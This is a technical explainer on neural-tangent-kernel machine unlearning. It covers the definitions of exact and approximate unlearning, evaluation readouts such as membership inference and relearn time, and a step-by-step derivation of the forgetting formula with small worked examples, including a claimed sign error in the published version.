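# Machine unlearning with the neural tangent kernel

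## What it means to remove training examples from a trained network

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. Neural-tangent-kernel unlearning is one method for neural networks. It treats a network's outputs as a linear function of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. This simplification lets it calculate in a single step the weight change that should remove the examples' influence. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) introduced the method for image classifiers.

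The first demand for unlearning came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", which they may invoke after a company has already trained a model on their data. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), most early research set out to serve such requests. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) gives other reasons to remove examples, which may be outdated, mislabeled, planted by an attacker or harmfully biased.

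### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

Training a network from initial weights w0 on a data set D produces the original model. The examples someone then asks to remove form the forget set, D_f, and the rest of D is the retain set, D_r. Deleting D_f from storage doesn't change the trained weights. Each example changed the weights many times during training, and each update depended on the earlier ones, so nobody can identify the part that came from D_f by inspecting the final weights.

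The obvious method is to train again from w0 on the retain set alone. This produces the retrained model, which is not trained on the forget set. However, every new request requires another full training run. SISA reduces the computation by splitting the data into shards, training a separate model on each, and retraining only the models whose shards contained forgotten examples. But Golatkar and colleagues point out that the operator must store several models and still retrain some of them.

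Training is usually random. The order of the examples depends on a random seed, for instance, so two retraining runs give two slightly different networks. Definitions of unlearning therefore compare probability distributions over weights. Write A for the training algorithm and U for the unlearning procedure. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call U exact if its output has the same distribution as A(D_r), for every data set and every forget set. Approximate unlearning asks only that the distance between the two distributions stay within a tolerance, under some stated measure of distance. One widely used version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a model reveals about any one person's data. It requires, for every set S of possible weights,

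Pr[U(A(D), D_f) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D_r) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and δ are small, someone who inspects the weights cannot tell with much confidence whether they came from unlearning or from retraining. If both are zero, the definition becomes the exact one.

Exact unlearning without full retraining is possible for simple models. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) builds classifiers from fixed features with a linear layer on top. Ridge regression, a form of least squares, sets that layer's weights, using the data only through two sums. To delete an example, one subtracts its share of the sums and solves again. The method also handles later stages of the pipeline, where the model labels extra data for itself. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched retraining every time, up to rounding error. Accuracy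 suffers, however. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a model with no part learned from images was 49% accurate, while an ordinary deep network in the same paper reached about 93%.

Most unlearning methods for deep networks are approximate, including the neural tangent kernel method. It is judged against a model retrained without the removed examples, though some researchers dispute this standard.

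### Why more error is not more forgetting

A network can still classify a photograph correctly after forgetting it. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and chose 100 images of one class to forget. The original model made no errors on those images. A model retrained without them misclassified 19.3% of them (with a standard deviation of 4.5 points over three runs), compared with 14.6% of ordinary test images. It could recognise most of the images it had never seen because the retain set still held thousands of others from the same class. When the forget set was the entire class, the retrained model got every image wrong.

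The correct error therefore depends on which examples are removed. Triantafillou and colleagues explain the difference with a memorization score from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman. The score for an example is the probability that a model trained on all the data predicts its label, minus the probability that a model trained without that example does. A typical photograph of a cat scores near zero, and removing it should change almost nothing. A photograph of a cat mislabelled as a chair scores high because a model would be unlikely to predict "chair" without training on that image, so correctly unlearning it changes the prediction.

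Matching a retrained model is not the goal in every application. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that for removing a bias, the error on the forget set should be as high as possible, since its labels reflect unwanted behaviour. For privacy, they argue that the error should be only as high as the retrained model's. Yoon and colleagues would use the word "unlearning" only when the comparison is with retraining. They are concerned with language models, where refusing to answer any question earns an excellent score on tests that count reproduced answers, even though a model retrained without the documents might well answer some of the questions.

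Overshooting can also reveal which data was deleted. Suppose an attacker has a photograph and wants to know whether its owner asked for deletion. If the model handles similar photographs well but this one unusually badly, the attacker can infer that the owner did. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, because the attempt to hide the data draws attention to it. They produced it by continuing to train a network with random labels on the forget set, then measured the entropy of its output probabilities, which is low when the network is confident and highest when it spreads its guess evenly over all classes. On the forgotten images, the entropy clustered around the value for pure guessing. The retrained model was only somewhat less confident on those images than on its training data, so the unusually high entropy under the random-label method exposed the images it was meant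 to conceal.

A perfect match with the retrained model prevents this, but it does not hide that a deletion took place. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attacked their own exact method, using small models that they had made overfit so that there would be something to leak. An attacker with only the new model did no better than chance, but one who also had the old model could pick out the deleted records with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Retraining would also leak this information to an attacker with both models.

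### Why hiding an output leaves the information in place

The easiest way to make a classifier stop naming a class is to delete that class's row from the final layer. Golatkar and colleagues used this as a baseline, which they called "hiding". When they forgot a whole CIFAR-10 class, hiding gave errors within a fraction of a percentage point of those from retraining: 100% on the forget set, zero on the retain set and about 21% on the test set. But hiding left every earlier layer unchanged, and anyone with the weights could attach a new row and train it. In their kernel paper, they write that changing the outputs "is not proper forgetting as the model still contains information".

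Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that scores based only on a model's outputs can't show whether it has lost what it learned from the forget set. They take any model whose outputs look right, add to its hidden layer all the features that the original model computed, and connect those features to the output with weights of zero. This leaves the outputs unchanged on every input, so any score that depends only on them is unchanged too, including the distance to the retrained model's outputs. Yet the hidden layer now contains everything the original model had extracted from the forget set. They also tried 14 methods of forgetting the digit 3 in a small image network. Almost all of them, including deleting the digit's output unit, reduced accuracy on the digit to 0.6% or less. But after the output unit was deleted, simple classifiers could still recover the digit from the hidden layers as well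 as they could in the original network.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) give some evidence in *Erased, but Not Gone* on whether such remnants matter in practice. They took networks that had forgotten a CIFAR-10 class, trained them further with five of the forgotten images, and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until accuracy on that class reached 90%. Seven of ten retrained models reached 90%, in 44 to 48 epochs. Networks treated with a method called SSD needed only 25 to 35, although SSD had brought their accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. The evidence is mixed, and there were only three runs per method. Networks treated with another method, Amnesiac, never recovered the class. Those treated with a third, SCRUB, recovered it in four or five epochs, but by then they had lost all accuracy on the other classes, so their speed is poor evidence of stored information.

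This is a reason for unlearning to match the distribution of the retrained weights. If it does, anything computed from the weights also has the same distribution as it would after retraining, so an attacker cannot distinguish unlearning from retraining better than by guessing, whatever test they use.

### Readout functions and what counts as success

In practice, experimenters can't directly compare two distributions over millions of weights, so they compare measurements. Golatkar and colleagues use the term "readout function" for any function of the weights that might reveal something about the forget set. The target is the value that the retrained model gives, usually averaged over a few random seeds.

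| Readout function | What it measures | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the forget set | Share of forgotten examples that the model misclassifies | The retrained model's error, which may be anywhere from 0 to 100% |
| Error on the retain set | Share of retained examples that the model misclassifies | The retrained model's error, usually close to zero |
| Error on the test set | Share of unseen examples that the model misclassifies | The retrained model's error; a higher value means damage to the model |
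| Relearn time | Epochs of further training until the model fits the forget set again | The retrained model's time; a shorter one suggests that information remains |
| Membership inference | How often an attack takes forgotten examples for training data | The retrained model's rate; a higher one means incomplete forgetting, a lower one a possible Streisand effect |
| Activation distance | Average gap between the model's output probabilities and the retrained model's | Zero, or as close to it as random variation in training allows |

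Golatkar and colleagues measure relearn time by continuing to train on the complete data set until the first epoch in which the loss on the forget set falls below the original model's loss on those examples. A retrained model may also relearn quickly if the retain set contains similar images, so relearn time means little unless it is compared with the retrained model's.

Membership inference attacks differ in design, so their scores are not directly comparable. In the kernel paper, the attacker sees only the entropy of the model's outputs. A classifier is trained on these values to separate the retain set from the test set, and is then applied to the forget set. The target is the rate the attack produces on the retrained model. The basic attack of Kurmanji and colleagues instead trains a classifier to separate forgotten examples from test examples by their losses, and the ideal score is 50%,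 which is chance. The attack scored between roughly 49% and 55% on their retrained models, so a gap of a few points should be given little weight. They also describe attacks of this kind as far weaker than the best ones in security research. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) cautions that a score near 50% does not by itself prove that unlearning succeeded.

The formula for activation distance comes from Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*. For each input x, let p(x) be the list of class probabilities that the unlearned model assigns, and p_r(x) the retrained model's list. The distance is the average over the chosen examples of

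Σ_k |p_k(x) − p_k,r(x)|,

where k runs over the classes. It is 0 when the two models agree completely and 2 when each puts all its probability on a different class. Experimenters can compute it separately on the forget, retain and test sets.

Of these six readouts, only relearn time depends on anything beyond the network's outputs, so a method can do well on the other five while the hidden layers still contain information about the removed examples. All six also need a retrained model for comparison. An operator who had that model would use it instead of unlearning, so the readouts are tools for judging methods in research.

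### Computing the retrained weights by algebra

For a model that is linear in its weights, one can compute the retrained weights without retraining. Suppose a model with one weight, f(x) = w·x, is fitted by least squares to three examples (x, y): (1, 1), (2, 4) and (1, 6). The best weight is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 15/6 = 2.5. Forgetting the third example means subtracting its 6 from the numerator and its 1 from the denominator. This gives 9/5 = 1.8, the same weight as training on only the first two examples, so the forgetting step is −0.7. With many weights, a matrix inverse replaces the division, and Golatkar and colleagues give the corresponding formula for linear regression.

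This is not possible with deep networks, because the effect of a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the others. The kernel method instead uses a linear approximation. Pre-trained weights often change only slightly during further training, and over such a small change, a linear function of the weights may describe the network's outputs well enough. If that description were exact, algebra would give the weights produced by training on all the data and those produced by training on the retain set alone. The difference between them is the change that removes the forget set.

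## The linearized network and its neural tangent kernel

Close to any point on a smooth curve, the tangent line is almost the same as the curve. The kernel method uses this fact on a network's outputs, treated as a function of the weights. Let f0(x) be the network's output on input x at the starting weights w0. The linearized network is the first-order Taylor expansion around w0:

f(x) = f0(x) + J(x)(w − w0).

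J(x) contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight, evaluated at w0. The expansion is linear in the weights, but it can still be a very complicated function of the input because f0 and J come from the full network.

A network with three weights is small enough to check the linearization by hand. Let f(x) = u·v·x + b, with initial weights u = 1, v = 2 and b = 0. Then f0(x) = 2x, and the derivatives with respect to u, v and b are J(x) = (2x, x, 1). If u and v each rise by 0.1, the true output at x = 1 goes from 2 to 2.31, and the linearized network gives 2.30. If they each rise by 1, the true output is 6 and the linearized network gives 5. The error at x = 1 is the product of the two changes, so making both changes ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller.

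Stacking the rows J(x) for all the examples in a data set gives the Jacobian matrix J. With N examples, C outputs per example and P weights, J has N·C rows and P columns. In the main experiments of Golatkar and colleagues, J had 2,500 rows, from 500 images in five classes, and millions of columns. The rows for the retain set form J_r, and those for the forget set form J_f.

### What an entry of the kernel means

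The neural tangent kernel is the matrix

Θ = J Jᵀ,

with N·C rows and N·C columns. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave it its name. Each entry is the inner product of two rows of J, so it compares the gradients of two outputs.

Suppose training takes one small step of size η on example A alone, with half the squared error as the loss. The weights change by η times the error on A times the gradient for A. In the linearized network, the output on another example B then changes by η times the error on A times the entry Θ_BA. A large positive entry means raising the output on A also raises the output on B. If the entry is zero, training on A doesn't change the output on B. If it is negative, the two outputs move in opposite directions.

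In the three-weight network, let example A be x = 1 with label 3, and example B be x = −1 with label −2. Their rows of the Jacobian are (2, 1, 1) and (−2, −1, 1), which gives this kernel:

| Θ | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −4 |
| B | −4 | 6 |

The starting outputs are 2 and −2, so the network is 1 too low on A and already correct on B. A step of size 0.01 on A raises its output by 0.06 and lowers the output on B by 0.04. The step makes the line steeper, which reduces the error on A but introduces one on B, which is on the other side of zero.

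### From gradient flow to the trained weights

Let Y be the labels of all the training examples, stacked in the same order as the rows of J, and let f and f0 now stand for the stacked outputs. The loss is ½‖f − Y‖². Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that the weights move continuously:

dw/dt = Jᵀ(Y − f).

In a linearized network, J is constant, and the outputs change at J times the rate of the weights:

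df/dt = Θ(Y − f).

This is a linear differential equation, and its solution gives the remaining error Y − f at time t as exp(−Θt)(Y − f0). Along each eigenvector of Θ, the error decays exponentially at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. The small kernel above has eigenvalue 10 for errors in the slope of the line and 2 for errors in its height, so training corrects the slope five times as fast. A real network has no such simple solution, because J changes as the weights move.

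Substituting the error into the equation for the weights and integrating from 0 to t gives

w(t) = w0 + Jᵀ Θ⁻¹ (I − exp(−Θt)) (Y − f0),

a formula that Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, use to predict the course of training without running it. If every eigenvalue of Θ is positive, the exponential dies away and training ends at

w = w0 + Jᵀ Θ⁻¹ (Y − f0).

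Ordinary gradient descent on the linearized network reaches the same end point if its steps are small enough. The supplement to the kernel paper prints the last bracket as f0 − Y, but this has the wrong sign, because weights computed that way would move the outputs away from the labels.

For the three-weight network, Y − f0 is (1, 0), and the formula gives u = 1.2, v = 2.1 and b = 0.5. With these weights, the linearized network outputs exactly 3 and −2, and the real network outputs 3.02 and −2.02. Gradient flow on the real network, from the same start, ends at u = 1.190, v = 2.101 and b = 0.5. The formula therefore overestimates the change in u by about 5%.

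The end point also determines the output on an input x outside the training set:

f(x) = f0(x) + J(x) Jᵀ Θ⁻¹ (Y − f0).

The product J(x)Jᵀ measures the similarity between the new input and each training example, just as the entries of Θ measure the similarity between training examples. Training the linearized network is therefore kernel regression, a standard method that predicts from similarities between examples.

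This derivation assumes that training runs forever, but Golatkar and colleagues stopped five epochs after the training error reached zero. They also used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which does not lead to a linear equation. To get one, they approximated the gradient of cross-entropy by a linear function of the outputs, which multiplies the kernel by a matrix for the curvature of the loss. They got better results by replacing that matrix with the identity, which amounts to giving cross-entropy the curvature of squared loss. They suggest that the curvature estimate may be wrong when the output probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

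### Why training ends at the nearest solution

When there are more weights than rows in the kernel, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. Moving the weights in any direction n with Jn = 0 leaves the linearized outputs on the training examples unchanged, and these directions make up the null space. The small network has three weights and two rows, so its null space is a single line. Raising u by 0.1 and lowering v by 0.2 changes neither linearized output, so u = 1.3, v = 1.9 and b = 0.5 fit the two labels as well as the weights found above.

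Gradient flow can't end at that alternative. The update Jᵀ(Y − f) is always a combination of the rows of J, which are all perpendicular to the null space, so training from w0 never moves the weights along the null space. Any other perfect fit differs from the trained weights by some null-space vector n, and by Pythagoras' theorem its squared distance from w0 is larger by ‖n‖². In the example, the trained weights are 0.548 from w0 and the alternative is 0.592 from it.

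This property makes it possible to predict the retrained weights as well as the retrained outputs. Infinitely many weight settings fit the retain set, but retraining from w0 leads to the one nearest w0. Applying the formula to the retain set alone gives the weights that the forgetting step should reach.

The argument holds only if Θ is invertible. Θ is not invertible if, for example, two training images are identical, because their rows of J are then identical too. It is also not invertible if J has more rows than there are weights.

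### Weight decay toward the starting weights

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. The usual penalty, ‖w‖², pulls the weights toward zero. Golatkar and colleagues replaced it with ‖w − w0‖², which pulls them toward the pretrained weights, w0. The usual penalty would also move the weights along the null space, where fitting the data doesn't constrain them. This would take them away from w0, the point around which the expansion is accurate.

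Write d for the displacement w − w0. Training the linearized network now minimizes

½‖f0 + Jd − Y‖² + (λ/2)‖d‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so λd = Jᵀ(Y − f0 − Jd). The displacement is therefore still a combination of the rows of J, and one can write it as d = Jᵀα for some vector α. It is enough to choose α so that λα = Y − f0 − Jd. Because Jd = JJᵀα = Θα, this becomes (Θ + λI)α = Y − f0, and the trained weights are

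w = w0 + Jᵀ (Θ + λI)⁻¹ (Y − f0).

Weight decay toward w0 thus replaces Θ with Θ + λI. The added term, which statisticians call a ridge, makes the matrix invertible even when Θ is not, because every eigenvalue is now at least λ, but the network no longer fits the labels exactly. Along an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue θ, training removes only a fraction θ/(θ + λ) of the starting error. In the small example with λ = 1, training removes 10/11 of the error in slope and 2/3 of the error in height, so the outputs end at 2.79 and −2.12 instead of 3 and −2.

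The ridge λ in the formula depends on whether the loss sums or averages the errors over the examples. The derivation above uses the sum. If the loss is an average over N examples, as in most training code, the ridge becomes Nλ, which shrinks slightly when examples are removed from the data set.

*Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (2019) proves the same correspondence for real networks that are wide enough, and uses the penalty to keep networks from memorizing wrong labels. The ridge formula has since become a substitute for retraining that takes little compute. In *On Unlearning for Time-Series Forecasting*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply it to the retained data to estimate what a retrained forecasting model would predict.

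### The infinite-width kernel and the kernel of a real network

The name "neural tangent kernel" refers to two objects. One is the matrix JJᵀ of an actual network at one setting of its weights. This matrix depends on the random draw of the starting weights and changes during training. In the three-weight network, the entry that compares A with itself grows from 6 to 6.83 by the end of gradient flow on the real network. The other is the limit of this kernel as the hidden layers become infinitely wide.

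Jacot and colleagues proved two theorems about fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, with starting weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. First, as the widths go to infinity, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed function of the two inputs. That function depends on the network's depth, its activation function and the variance of the starting weights, but not on the particular draw. Second, in the same limit, the kernel stays constant during training. When they trained networks of two widths for 200 steps, the kernel grew noticeably with 500 units per layer and hardly changed with 10,000.

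Lee and colleagues proved a bound on how closely a wide network follows its linearization. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights and n units in every hidden layer. It requires squared loss, a learning rate below a certain threshold, and a limiting kernel whose eigenvalues are all positive. With high probability, the outputs of the real and linearized networks then differ by at most order 1/√n throughout training. Each weight moves very little in a wide network, which keeps the linearization accurate, but so many weights move together that the outputs still change enough to fit the labels.

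A finite-width network's own kernel predicts its training more accurately than the infinite-width kernel does. Lee and colleagues found this for a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 photographs. In a network of width n, the kernel changes during training by an amount of order 1/n, but it differs from the infinite-width kernel by a larger amount, of order 1/√n. Unlearning methods therefore compute Θ from the actual network.

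Golatkar and colleagues write that, unlike the original theory, their method does not need infinitely wide networks. This is correct for the algebra, since the formulas for the trained weights hold for a linearized network of any width. But infinite width guarantees that the real network behaves like the linearized one, and without it the unlearning method needs another justification for that assumption.

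### Why fine-tuning might be close to linear

Golatkar and colleagues look for it in fine-tuning, the further training of a network that has already learned from other data. They pretrained convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, and then fine-tuned them on a small part of CIFAR-10. The theorems of Jacot and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues don't cover this case, because the networks are finite and the starting weights come from earlier training instead of a Gaussian draw. The method relies instead on pretrained weights changing little. As evidence, Golatkar and colleagues plotted the loss around the pretrained weights and found it smooth and almost convex. The paths of training with and without the forget set also stayed close together. They are more guarded in their later paper on mixed-privacy forgetting, where they write that if the weights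 change little, "we can hope for a linear approximation" that performs about as well as fine-tuning the whole network.

Theory for pretrained networks came later. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) set two conditions for what they call kernel behaviour. Each training step must change the outputs by about as much as the first-order expansion predicts, and the gradients must stay about the same as before training. Small steps usually meet the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet because it must hold throughout training. The paper proves that fine-tuning can meet both as a pretrained language model becomes infinitely wide, if the new task is phrased as filling in a missing word and the wide model can already do it almost perfectly. The starting error is then close to zero, so the weights need to change very little.

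That proof does not extend to image classifiers with a newly initialized output layer, whose starting error is large. The evidence for images is experimental. Malladi and colleagues cite earlier work in which kernel regression with a pretrained network's kernel came within six percentage points of the accuracy of fine-tuning on several recognition tasks. The evidence for large language models is similar. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites a proof of the linear approximation only for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights, and cites experiments for pretrained networks.

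Many papers assume that fine-tuning is linear. For example, the theory of repeated deletion requests in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the expansion is valid throughout training. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether a penalty on ‖w − w0‖² can make fine-tuning linear. For squared loss, they prove that the penalty keeps the weights within a distance of w0 proportional to the starting error divided by the penalty strength λ. Without the penalty, their bound on this distance grows throughout training. Their bound on the gap between the outputs of the real and linearized networks grows with training time even when the penalty is strong, so it can't guarantee a close match at the end of a long run.

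They tested the penalty on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The table shows some of their results. "Distance" is how far the trained weights moved, and "gap" is the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearized counterpart.

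| Penalty λ | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty brings the two models closer together with little loss of accuracy, as long as λ stays well below 50. The distances support this conclusion better than the gaps do. On SST-2, a penalty of 1 cut the distance to about a fifth of its unpenalized value, but the gap grew from 2.79 to 3.22. Keeping the weights near w0 therefore helps less reliably than the Taylor argument suggests. On CoLA, the strongest penalty removed only about a quarter of the gap, and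 accuracy fell by five points.

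## The forgetting step, derived from the kernel matrices

Training the linearized network on all the data ends at one set of weights, and training it on the retain set alone ends at another. Write e for the labels minus the starting outputs, with e_r for the part that belongs to the retain set and e_f for the part that belongs to the forget set. Without weight decay, the two end points are

w(all) = w0 + Jᵀ Θ⁻¹ e,

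w(retain) = w0 + J_rᵀ Θ_rr⁻¹ e_r,

where Θ_rr is the kernel of the retain set. The forgetting step is w(retain) − w(all), the change that takes the original model to the retrained one. The order of subtraction is a matter of convention. *MUSO* (2024), which proposes a different unlearning method, describes the kernel approach with the difference the other way round, as original weights minus unlearned weights, so there one subtracts it from the original.

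A program can compute both end points and take the difference. Expanding that difference by hand takes more work, but it shows why forgetting some examples requires a large change in the weights while forgetting others requires none.

### Splitting the kernel into blocks

List the retain examples first, so that J consists of J_r stacked on top of J_f. The kernel then falls into four blocks:

| Θ | Retain columns | Forget columns |
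|---|---|---|
| Retain rows | Θ_rr = J_r J_rᵀ | Θ_rf = J_r J_fᵀ |
| Forget rows | Θ_fr = J_f J_rᵀ | Θ_ff = J_f J_fᵀ |

The two mixed blocks are transposes of each other. Golatkar and colleagues forgot 25 of their 500 images, so Θ_rr had 2,375 rows and columns and Θ_ff had 125.

The formula for w(all) contains the inverse of the whole kernel. A standard identity expresses that inverse through the blocks. Define

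M = [Θ_ff − Θ_fr Θ_rr⁻¹ Θ_rf]⁻¹.

The inverse is then:

| Θ⁻¹ | Retain columns | Forget columns |
|---|---|---|
| Retain rows | Θ_rr⁻¹ + Θ_rr⁻¹ Θ_rf M Θ_fr Θ_rr⁻¹ | −Θ_rr⁻¹ Θ_rf M |
| Forget rows | −M Θ_fr Θ_rr⁻¹ | M |

Multiplying this table by Θ gives the identity matrix, which confirms it. Multiplying it by e gives one coefficient for each row of J. The coefficients for the forget rows are

α_f = M (e_f − Θ_fr Θ_rr⁻¹ e_r),

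and those for the retain rows are

α_r = Θ_rr⁻¹ e_r − Θ_rr⁻¹ Θ_rf α_f.

The trained weights are w0 plus each row of J times its coefficient, or w0 + J_rᵀ α_r + J_fᵀ α_f. Substituting for α_r gives

w(all) = w0 + J_rᵀ Θ_rr⁻¹ e_r + J_fᵀ α_f − J_rᵀ Θ_rr⁻¹ Θ_rf α_f.

The first two terms on the right are w(retain). Because Θ_rf = J_r J_fᵀ, the last two have J_fᵀ α_f as a common factor, and they combine into P J_fᵀ α_f with

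P = I − J_rᵀ Θ_rr⁻¹ J_r.

Moving that term to the other side gives the retrained weights:

w(retain) = w(all) − P J_fᵀ M (e_f − Θ_fr Θ_rr⁻¹ e_r).

### A calculation with two examples

Suppose a linear model has two weights, both starting at zero. The retain example has gradient (1, 0) and label 1, so its output is the first weight. The forget example has gradient (1, 1) and label 3, so its output is the sum of the two weights. Only the weights (1, 2) fit both labels. Training on the retain example alone never changes the second weight, so the weights end at (1, 0). The forgetting step from (1, 2) to (1, 0) must therefore be (0, −2).

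The formula gives the same result. Here the kernel blocks are single numbers, with Θ_rr, Θ_rf and Θ_fr equal to 1 and Θ_ff equal to 2. M is 1/(2 − 1) = 1, and the bracketed term is 3 − 1 = 2. P sets the first component of any vector to zero and leaves the second unchanged, so it turns the forget gradient (1, 1) into (0, 1). The step is −(0, 1) × 1 × 2 = (0, −2). It lowers the output on the forget example from 3 to 1, the same output as a model trained only on the retain example.

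### P protects the retained outputs

Subtracting the forget example's own contribution, J_fᵀ α_f, from the weights is not enough, because the retain example's coefficient also has to change. In the calculation above, α_f is 2 and α_r is −1, so the forget example contributes (2, 2). Subtracting that would leave (−1, 0), and the output on the retain example would fall from 1 to −1. The retain coefficient was negative only because the forget example's contribution made the shared first weight too large. Without the forget example, the retain coefficient has to be 1.

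P makes this adjustment. Multiplying it by J_r gives

J_r P = J_r − J_r J_rᵀ Θ_rr⁻¹ J_r = J_r − J_r = 0,

so a change of weights that has passed through P cannot alter any linearized output on the retain set. Geometrically, each forget gradient has a part that is a combination of retain gradients and a part perpendicular to all of them. P discards the first part and keeps the perpendicular one. Leaving the retained outputs alone is correct in this setting because the original and retrained linearized networks both fit the retained labels exactly.

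The same fact leads to a shorter formula. Apply P to the whole displacement w(all) − w0. Everything built from retain gradients vanishes, and what remains is P J_fᵀ α_f, so

w(retain) = w(all) − P (w(all) − w0).

In the example, the displacement is (1, 2), and P keeps (0, 2). Forgetting therefore deletes the part of the displacement that is perpendicular to every retained gradient. This version doesn't use the forget examples, but it requires the original weights to be the exact solution of the linearized problem without weight decay. A real network's weights never meet this condition exactly.

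### M corrects for overlap among the forgotten examples

The inverse of M is J_f P J_fᵀ, the kernel of the forget set computed from only the perpendicular parts of the gradients. With one forget row, M is 1 divided by the squared length of the perpendicular part of that row's gradient. When this part is long, a small change in the weights along it changes the output a lot, so it needs a small coefficient.

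With several forget examples, M also prevents double counting. The earlier example can be extended with a third weight and a second forget example, which has gradient (1, 1, 1) and label 3. The retain example's gradient becomes (1, 0, 0), and the first forget example's becomes (1, 1, 0). The weights (1, 2, 0) fit all three labels, and training on the retain example alone gives (1, 0, 0), so the forgetting step is (0, −2, 0).

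Both forget outputs have to fall by 2, but a step along either of their perpendicular gradients, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), changes both outputs. Without M, the update would subtract twice each gradient, for a step of (0, −4, −2), and the forget outputs would drop to −1 and −3 instead of 1. M turns the required changes (2, 2) into the coefficients (2, 0), because subtracting twice the first gradient lowers both outputs by 2.

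### The bracket is the retrained model's error

A linearized network trained only on the retain set predicts f0 + Θ_fr Θ_rr⁻¹ e_r on the forget set, where f0 is the network's initial output on those examples. Subtracting this prediction from the forget labels gives e_f − Θ_fr Θ_rr⁻¹ e_r, the bracketed term in the formula. This term is therefore the error the retrained model would make on the forget set, and it can be computed without retraining.

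The bracket also determines how far the outputs on the forget set move. Multiplying the step by J_f gives −J_f P J_fᵀ M times the bracket. Since J_f P J_fᵀ is the inverse of M, the two cancel, and the outputs change by exactly minus the bracket. This moves them from the labels, which the original model fits, to the retrained model's predictions.

If the rest of the data already predicts a forget example correctly, the model's output on that example needs no change. Suppose the forget label in the two-weight example were 1 instead of 3. Training on both examples would then end at (1, 0), as would training on the retain example alone, so the bracket and the step would both be zero. Photographs with memorization scores near zero are close to this case, unlike mislabelled ones.

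A forget example can have a zero in the bracket and still have a nonzero coefficient. In the three-weight example, let the second forget label be 1, which a model trained on the retain example alone predicts correctly. The bracket is then (2, 0), but the coefficients are (4, −2). The second coefficient cancels the effect that removing the first forget example would have on the output for the second.

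### The step on a network that is not linear

The three-weight network f(x) = u·v·x + b is small enough to retrain for comparison. Let B (x = −1, label −2) be the example to forget and A (x = 1, label 3) the one to retain.

The starting network is already correct on B, so e_f is zero. But training on A alone lowers the linearized output on B to −2.67, so the bracket, which is the label minus this output, is 0.67. With Θ_rr = Θ_ff = 6 and Θ_rf = −4, M is 0.3, and the perpendicular part of B's gradient is (−0.667, −0.333, 1.667). The step is (0.133, 0.067, −0.333). The table shows the result of adding this step to the weights of the real network, trained by gradient flow.

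| Real network | u | v | b | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A and B | 1.190 | 2.101 | 0.500 | 3.00 | −2.00 |
| After the forgetting step | 1.323 | 2.168 | 0.167 | 3.04 | −2.70 |
| Retrained on A alone | 1.312 | 2.173 | 0.150 | 3.00 | −2.70 |

The original weights are 0.378 from the retrained ones, and the step reduces that distance to 0.021. The output on B matches the retrained model's to two decimal places. The output on A rises slightly above its label because P preserves only the linearized outputs, while the real network's output also includes the product of the changes in u and v. The weight changes are small, so the agreement is not evidence about large networks, but it confirms the direction of the step on a nonlinear model.

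### A wrong sign in the published formula

Golatkar and colleagues state the result as Proposition 2 of the kernel paper, and their P and M are the ones derived above. But their formula, in the same notation, is

w(all) + P J_fᵀ M (e_f + Θ_fr Θ_rr⁻¹ e_r),

with a plus sign in both places where the derivation gives a minus. In the two-weight example, the bracket becomes 3 + 1 = 4 and the step becomes (0, 4). The weights end at (1, 6) instead of (1, 0), and the output on the forget example rises to 7 instead of falling to 1.

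Multiplied out, the correct step is P J_fᵀ M (Θ_fr Θ_rr⁻¹ e_r − e_f). The printed formula differs only in the sign of e_f, so replacing Y_f − f0(D_f) with f0(D_f) − Y_f corrects it. The printed formula gives the right answer when e_f is zero, so a test on the u, v, b network above would not reveal the mistake.

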